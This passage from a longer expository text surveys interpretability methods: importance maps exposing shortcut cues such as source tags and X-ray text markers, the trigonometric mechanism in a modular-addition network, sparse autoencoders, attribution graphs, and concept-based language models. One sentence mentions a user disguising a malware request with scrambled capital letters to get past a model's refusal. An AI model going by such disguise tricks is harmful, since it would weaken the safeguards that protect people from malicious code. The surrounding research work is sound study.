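The distinction between classifier and brain would matter most to anyone who wanted to act on a map. McClure and colleagues suggest that maps of the difference between two classes could show which activity would have to change to move a person from one state to the other, for instance through brain stimulation. A faithful map can show what change would make the classifier output the other state, but stimulating those voxels would change the person's state only if that state depends on the same activity the classifier uses. Testing this requires intervening on the brain.

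## Finding wrong cues with importance maps

Anyone with an image classifier can test a map by editing a picture and running the classifier again, which is easier than stimulating someone's brain. Maps have helped researchers find several classifiers that gave right answers for the wrong reason. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces.

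### A source tag on pictures of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a linear SVM whose features, called Fisher vectors, summarise small brightness patterns in a picture. They recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the SVM.

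Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps for both classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the SVM's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. They then looked through the data and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

To test the suspicion, they erased the tag from a horse picture. The SVM no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the SVM's output became "horse". Because these edits do not involve the map, they prove that the SVM depended on the tag even if relevance propagation were a poor method.

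The misled classifier was the linear one. Its weights did not reveal the problem because they apply to Fisher vectors, which are computed from the picture in several nonlinear steps, so no single weight corresponds to the tag.

The network also relied on a wrong cue, the padding at the edges of pictures. It accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the gaps by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding is mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for an aeroplane. Nobody suspected this cue, and the researchers missed it when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, one at a time. They found it only after a program had grouped the maps by similarity, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

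### Text on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many early data sets combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources could help a network guess the diagnosis.

Here the researchers first noticed that the networks were less accurate on new data, then used maps to find out why. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers then altered X-rays, both with generative programs and by hand. An article from the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, lists text markers among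 the medically irrelevant cues. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists the patient's position as another cue for COVID-19 and gives similar examples from other diseases, such as pen marks in pictures of skin lesions.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out wrong cues. If a second hospital marks its X-rays the same way as the first, a network that relies on the marks will still be accurate there, but an importance map could reveal that it relies on them.

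Wrong cues can also spread from one network to many classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues studied networks that learn to represent images without class labels. Other programmers then build classifiers on these networks. One network in the study was PubMedCLIP, made for medical images. The researchers used its output to train a COVID-19 classifier on 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none showing COVID-19, and 535 from a mixed online collection. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the institutes correctly, but labelled 40% of the uninfected people in the online collection as infected.

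Because PubMedCLIP does not output a class, Kauffmann and colleagues mapped what made it represent two X-rays as similar. Their method scores pairs of features, one from each image. For two infected patients, the highest scores linked the text on one X-ray to the text on the other. The same method showed that CLIP, a general image network, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, so that it could no longer help tell them apart, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. CLIP was therefore sensitive to the logo but did not need it for most of its correct answers.

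Another of their tests gives less direct evidence. Maps for two other networks highlighted people instead of the fish they were holding. When the researchers kept only the fish pictures that included people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for one network and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the other. Those pictures may simply be harder to classify, although the accuracy of a network trained with class labels was generally more stable in these comparisons.

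### The edge of the brain

A map can also highlight something that is partly a wrong cue and partly a real sign of disease. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers often remove the skull from such scans before training, leaving a sharp edge between the brain and a black background. The highest scores in the maps were mostly along that edge.

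This suggested that the networks relied on the outline of the brain more than on the contrast between grey and white matter. To test it, Tinauer and colleagues turned the scans into pure black and white, which removes that contrast, and trained new networks on them. They tried three brightness thresholds, measured relative to the typical brightness of white matter. These are the average accuracies, rounded:

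| Scans | With skull | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78% | 82% |

With the skull removed, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points at every threshold, so shape was almost enough to reach the original accuracy. But as in the remove-and-retrain test, this accuracy came from newly trained networks, so it does not prove that the original networks ignored the tissue inside the brain. The maps give some further support, because among scans without a skull, the maps for black-and-white scans had correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the original scans. A more direct test would be to move the edge slightly and run the same trained network again.

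The edge is also a different kind of cue from a source tag, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use brain volume as a sign of it. Tinauer and colleagues call the edge a shortcut because preprocessing introduces it and it may make networks rely less on more specific changes in the tissue. A map can show that the edge matters, but deciding whether a network should rely on it takes medical knowledge.

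### Cues that nobody suspects

In these successful cases, researchers had usually noticed something odd in a map and recognised what it was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps also help someone who does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

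To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for any cue and class. They then compared the maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The ideal map in the table highlights only the tag. These are the results for hand X-rays:

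| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious with normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that maps can confirm a visible cue if the user knows about it and looks at images that contain it. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps also highlighted the tag for networks whose class decisions hardly depended on it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were even closer to the ideal map than those of spurious networks (0.76 compared with 0.71). Some of these highlights may be correct, since a tag can slightly change a network's scores without changing the class it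 predicts. But a user who sees the tag highlighted cannot tell whether the network's class decision depends on it.

The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Their figures are less clear-cut, because three of the four methods gave quite different maps for the two kinds of network. Still, a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag, and someone inspecting a single network has no normal one to compare it with. In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure of whether explanations differ when a network relies on an unknown cue, and argues that some explanations may be effective. A program that can compare many networks could use a measurable difference, but a person might still not recognise its cause.

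Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been told about possible wrong cues, the median for a spurious network was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. For a normal network it was 4 either way. So the maps made people somewhat more doubtful about the spurious network, but not enough to reject it. Telling people about possible cues did not help those with maps, whose median stayed at 3. The only group to reject a spurious network had been told about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses.

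The researchers had trouble detecting the blurred background with maps even when they knew about it. Unlike a tag, blur is a property of a whole area, and highlighting that area does not show which of its properties matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* finds such cues by examining the data instead of the network. It uses programs that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If a program can tell infected from uninfected patients better than chance, that property is a cue in the data set. Sharpness and contrast were both cues in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals.

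Another solution is to map something other than pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each picture with pictures of flawless products. The pixel maps mainly highlighted the defects, along with some irrelevant background. When the researchers divided the scores between coarse and fine detail, the background scores came mostly from very fine detail. They then switched to a resizing method that smooths fine detail. This improved the quality of the pictures but removed what the program relied on, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

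### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

When there is no known artificial cue, researchers often compare maps with areas experts have marked. *MedicalPatchNet* uses two common measures for chest X-rays. The hit rate is the share of images in which the highest point of the map falls inside the marked area. Intersection over union is the area that the map and the marking share, divided by the total area they cover together. If a map highlights 400 pixels, including all 100 that a radiologist marked, its intersection over union is only 0.25, even if its highest point falls inside the marked area and counts as a hit.

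Overlap may be poor because the network uses the diseased tissue but the map highlights something else, or because the map correctly shows that the network relies on a text marker. It may also be poor when both the map and the classifier work properly, because a network needs only enough evidence to choose a class. The networks in *MedicalPatchNet* were trained on 223,414 X-rays with disease labels but no marked locations, so nothing in training required them to use the whole diseased area. A network may also use adjacent healthy tissue as a suppressor, to cancel noise.

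Applying the same map method to different networks can help separate these explanations. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compared Grad-CAM maps from several networks with boxes drawn by a radiologist. The maps located small nodules relatively poorly for two networks and particularly well for a third, which had an added attention mechanism. The networks must account for at least part of that difference, though Grad-CAM may also be more faithful to some networks than to others.

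An importance map can also overlap well with a radiologist's marking when the classifier relies on a wrong cue. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes classifiers that recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A drain often lies in or near the affected lung, so a coarse map could match the marking even if the network responded only to the drain. Excluding images with drains reduced the classifiers' performance in that study, and this drop could not have been predicted from the overlap. It suggests the classifiers would do worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

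### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a completely accurate explanation may not help people notice mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everything else, including the predictions, was the same.

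People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not.

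In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it essentially disappeared for people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. Warning users about unusual inputs may therefore help more than showing them how the model works.

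The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to radiologists or programmers. Unfaithful explanations could account for disappointing results with maps, but not for these errors, because a linear model's weights are faithful.

Studies of maps have also found limited benefits. Adebayo and colleagues summarise one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its output for new images. In another, by Nguyen and colleagues, maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

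### Testing a suspicion

If a map highlights a tag, the tag is worth testing, even though the map might be wrong. The switching test that Adebayo and colleagues used to classify their networks suits this because it needs only the classifier and some edited images. A careful tester would also paste a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place, because any unfamiliar object might disturb the output. If the tag moves 90 of 100 images into the suspected class and the patch moves only five, the classifier depends on the tag. If the tag moves no more images than the patch, the map was a false alarm, and the tester has lost only the time spent on the test.

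A map that looks sensible is much weaker evidence, because there is no particular suspicion to test. A wrong cue may be blur or fine detail, or it may be missing from the images inspected. A hospital whose maps highlight only lungs still needs to test the classifier on X-rays from other scanners and other groups of patients.

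## Explanations built from a network's internal features

Editing a picture can show that a classifier depends on a source tag, but not what the classifier does with the tag. An account of the computation would identify the intermediate quantities and explain how the network builds them from the input and combines them into the output. For the XOR network, the whole account is that one hidden unit adds the two input features, another measures how far their sum exceeds 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second. Researchers also call these intermediate quantities features, so the term "internal features" helps distinguish them from the input features.

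### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an account of this kind for a network that learned its own method during training. The network does addition modulo 113. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. As *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out, this is a classification problem, here with 113 classes. The network is a single-layer transformer with 512 hidden units, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number enters as a list of 113 values, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the input doesn't show that 5 is next to 6.

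*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) illustrates the idea behind the network's method with 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12 on a clock face, where 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, where 2 is.

The network represents the angle of each number by its cosine and sine. For two numbers a and b, it combines these using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

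sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. For every possible answer c, the network then computes

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. The products in the first two formulas are interactions between a and b. The last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer.

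With only one frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score 0.998, so the network adds up the results for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while the next number up scores about −2.

An importance map with one score for each of the two input numbers could show only that both matter. Both would also matter in a network that subtracted them or had memorised a table of answers. This network did memorise at first. It soon got its training pairs right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the training loss rose when they removed the five frequencies from the output. They found that the trigonometric method began to form at about pass 1,400, long before the network could add new pairs.

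### Taking out the frequencies

The weights and hidden activity closely fit the proposed method. In each of 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The weights from the hidden units to the outputs lie almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in hidden activity.

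A good fit does not prove that the network uses these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on them:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. The improvements in the second and third rows matter less, because the original loss was already close to zero. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the output of each of the 433 hidden units with its formula, which raised the loss by 3% and did not affect accuracy.

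The formulas describe what the hidden units output, but they do not explain how ReLU produces something so close to a product of waves. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes a similar gap in the study of another addition method, where researchers confirmed what the hidden layer did by running every possible input.

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls that other method the "pizza". It averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that angle gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. For opposite numbers such as 8 and 2, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Networks learn one method or the other depending on their width and use of attention, and some combine several imperfect versions of the pizza method.

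The networks may be more alike than this suggests. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that networks trained on this task tend to arrange their output scores in the same way. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. But modular addition has a mathematical structure that researchers can recognise, whereas nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for in a network that processes photographs or language. Nanda and colleagues also say their analysis took a lot of manual work.

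### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding internal features automatically. It is meant for networks in superposition, where each hidden unit helps represent many concepts. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), researchers record a language model's hidden activity on many texts, train the autoencoder on that activity, and then interpret the features it finds.

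The autoencoder is itself a small network, with a dictionary of items that usually outnumber the hidden units. It processes a list of hidden activity h in two steps:

- encoding: z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e), which gives the strength of every item;
- reconstruction: ĥ = Dz + c, which adds up the items' directions, each multiplied by its strength.

Training sets the weights E and D and the biases c and e to minimise

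‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest strengths.

The earlier triangle, with three concepts in two hidden units, shows why this can work. When only the second concept is active, the hidden activity is (−0.5, 0.87). An item pointing in that direction reproduces this activity with a strength of 1. Items aligned with the hidden units would need a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the penalty favours the concept's own direction.

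The penalty also makes strengths too low. If λ is 0.1, the best strength for that item is 0.95 instead of 1, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the error it adds. The penalty may also lead the autoencoder to merge concepts. Suppose a network represents wheels by (1, 0) and windows by (0, 1), and the two nearly always appear together. Representing both with separate items takes a total strength of 2, while one item pointing halfway between them takes only 1.41. The autoencoder would then learn a single item for "wheels and windows", even if later layers treat the two differently.

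Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 hidden units into more than 4,000 features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The label describes when the feature is active, but to find out what the feature does, researchers have to change its activation and observe the effect on the network.

### Tracing the steps in a language model

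A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how its items arise from earlier layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, therefore used a related network, the cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the hidden units' outputs from their inputs, rather than reproducing a layer's activity, and each of its items can contribute to several later layers. Its items can therefore replace the original hidden units, which gives a "replacement model".

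The replacement model is far from a perfect copy. For a small 18-layer language model, a replacement with 10 million items chose the same next token (a word or word fragment) as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" that supply whatever the replacement model missed on that prompt, and they fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. The result matches the original output exactly. Each item's input becomes a sum over its sources, where each source contributes its strength times a fixed weight. Each item therefore acts like a small linear classifier whose inputs are the items before it, but only for this prompt.

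The attribution graph draws these terms as arrows from the prompt, through the items, to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. The reduced graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar items by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An importance map over the words might highlight "capital" and "Dallas", but that would be consistent with either a memorised phrase or an inference through Texas. The paper's graph of the model's internal features contains both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and a route through features for Texas.

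They tested the second route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas items weakened the Texas items but barely affected the items for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas items with California items, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas items influence the answer, because the prediction was specific and the test intervened on the original model.

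The same model appears to do ordinary addition quite differently from addition on a circle. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the items for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning (6 + 6) predicts 92. The graph therefore identified the right path but did not exactly predict the effects of suppressing parts of it.

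### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of the mechanism.

Reconstruction error leaves these explanations incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest dictionary and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which has 30 million items. The graph represents this error as nodes with no arrows leading into them, so an explanation stops when it reaches one. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

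Fixing the attention weights also hides how the model computed them. In one example, the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A later extension of the method helps by attributing the attention between two positions to pairs of features, one at each position.

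The items may also be too specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes twelve of the researchers' test prompts with the word "during", but no single item is active for all twelve. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but split concepts even further. An autoencoder or transcoder also starts from random weights, so training it again can produce a different dictionary. Finding an item for "during" in one dictionary therefore doesn't show that the language model has a matching part.

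Finally, a replacement model may reach the right output by different steps from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and its local replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. In 2025, Anthropic made outside checks easier by releasing a version of the software for openly released models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

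### Two classifiers of internal features

The items can also be used as inputs to a classifier, which allows another comparison between linear classifiers and networks. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this with sentences from film reviews. They ran these through GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, and recorded 32,768 items from a sparse autoencoder at the last token of each sentence.

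A linear classifier with an L1 penalty classified reviews as positive or negative with 76.1% accuracy. A network with 32 hidden units reached 73.5%, using only 116 items that had a nonzero weight in the linear classifier and were active in at least 5% of sentences. These results are modest for a simple practical task, although a classifier that used only a list of positive and negative words reached only 62.9%.

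To check the importance scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened each of the 116 items in GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these effects. The correlations for size use the absolute values of both. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

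| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Network | Size of incoming weights | −0.01 | no sign |
| Network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

(For the linear classifier, integrated gradients and gradient × input are identical to SHAP. For the network, gradient × input uses the difference from an average baseline.)

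Only the linear classifier's weights predicted direction. SHAP failed to predict it for the linear classifier as well as the network, so the result doesn't show that linear classifiers can be explained and networks cannot. SHAP probably failed on the linear classifier because of how the researchers averaged the scores. In a linear classifier, an item's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average strength in the test sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection, so the difference and the sign of the score are mostly due to chance. For example, if an item has a weight of 2 and an average strength of 0.49 in the test sentences and 0.50 in the background, its score is −0.02, even though strengthening the item raises the classifier's output.

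The network's average scores have a similar problem, so they are weak evidence that its directions cannot be found. Scores for individual sentences did somewhat better. Among the active items, the average correlation between SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the network.

The study does show a practical advantage of the linear classifier, which has one signed weight per item that holds for every sentence and requires no baseline. The network has 32 incoming weights per item. Their overall size has no sign and didn't predict the size of the effect. An average of the network's slopes would have been a closer equivalent to the linear weights, but Xie and Al-Moubayed did not test one.

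They also measured the effects on GPT-2, not on the two classifiers. A score could describe a classifier perfectly and still fail this test if the classifier relied on items that GPT-2 does not use to choose its next word. Brain researchers have the same problem, because a decoder can rely on activity that the brain does not use. The evidence is limited to one model, layer and task. When the researchers repeated the tests with ten random selections of 20 items, no result remained significant after correction across all the selections.

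Attribution graphs show only active items, and Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar weakness in SHAP scores for the linear classifier, which were much better at finding what was present than what was missing. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, the scores distinguished the items that changed from others fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

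### Models that include their own explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can understand, rather than on opaque models explained after the fact. An explanation that agreed with a model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that understandable models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data whose features are already meaningful.

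Additive models lose accuracy when interactions between inputs matter, and no purely additive model can compute XOR. Photographs and text are harder still, because a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach to language in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion adjustable numbers and a layer of concepts before its output layer. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder. To provide labels for training, the developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to annotate over a trillion tokens of text.

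Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in masked tokens, so an input with a missing token resembles its training data. This reduces the problem that deletion tests have with photographs, where blanking out a region can produce an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept directly, since the model uses it to compute the output.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differed in other ways. Their series of smaller models with and without the concept layer is a better test, and there the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with the amount of computation. The developers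 produced these results themselves and also chose the measures of interpretability.

The exact sum explains only the last step. If "Austin" gets most of its score from a concept labelled "Texas", the sum shows how much that concept contributed, but not how the transformer layers below it got from "Dallas" to "Texas". Those layers are still an ordinary multilayer network. The label may also be too narrow, since training can put other useful information into the same concept. Some of the score also comes from unlabelled concepts and from the remainder.
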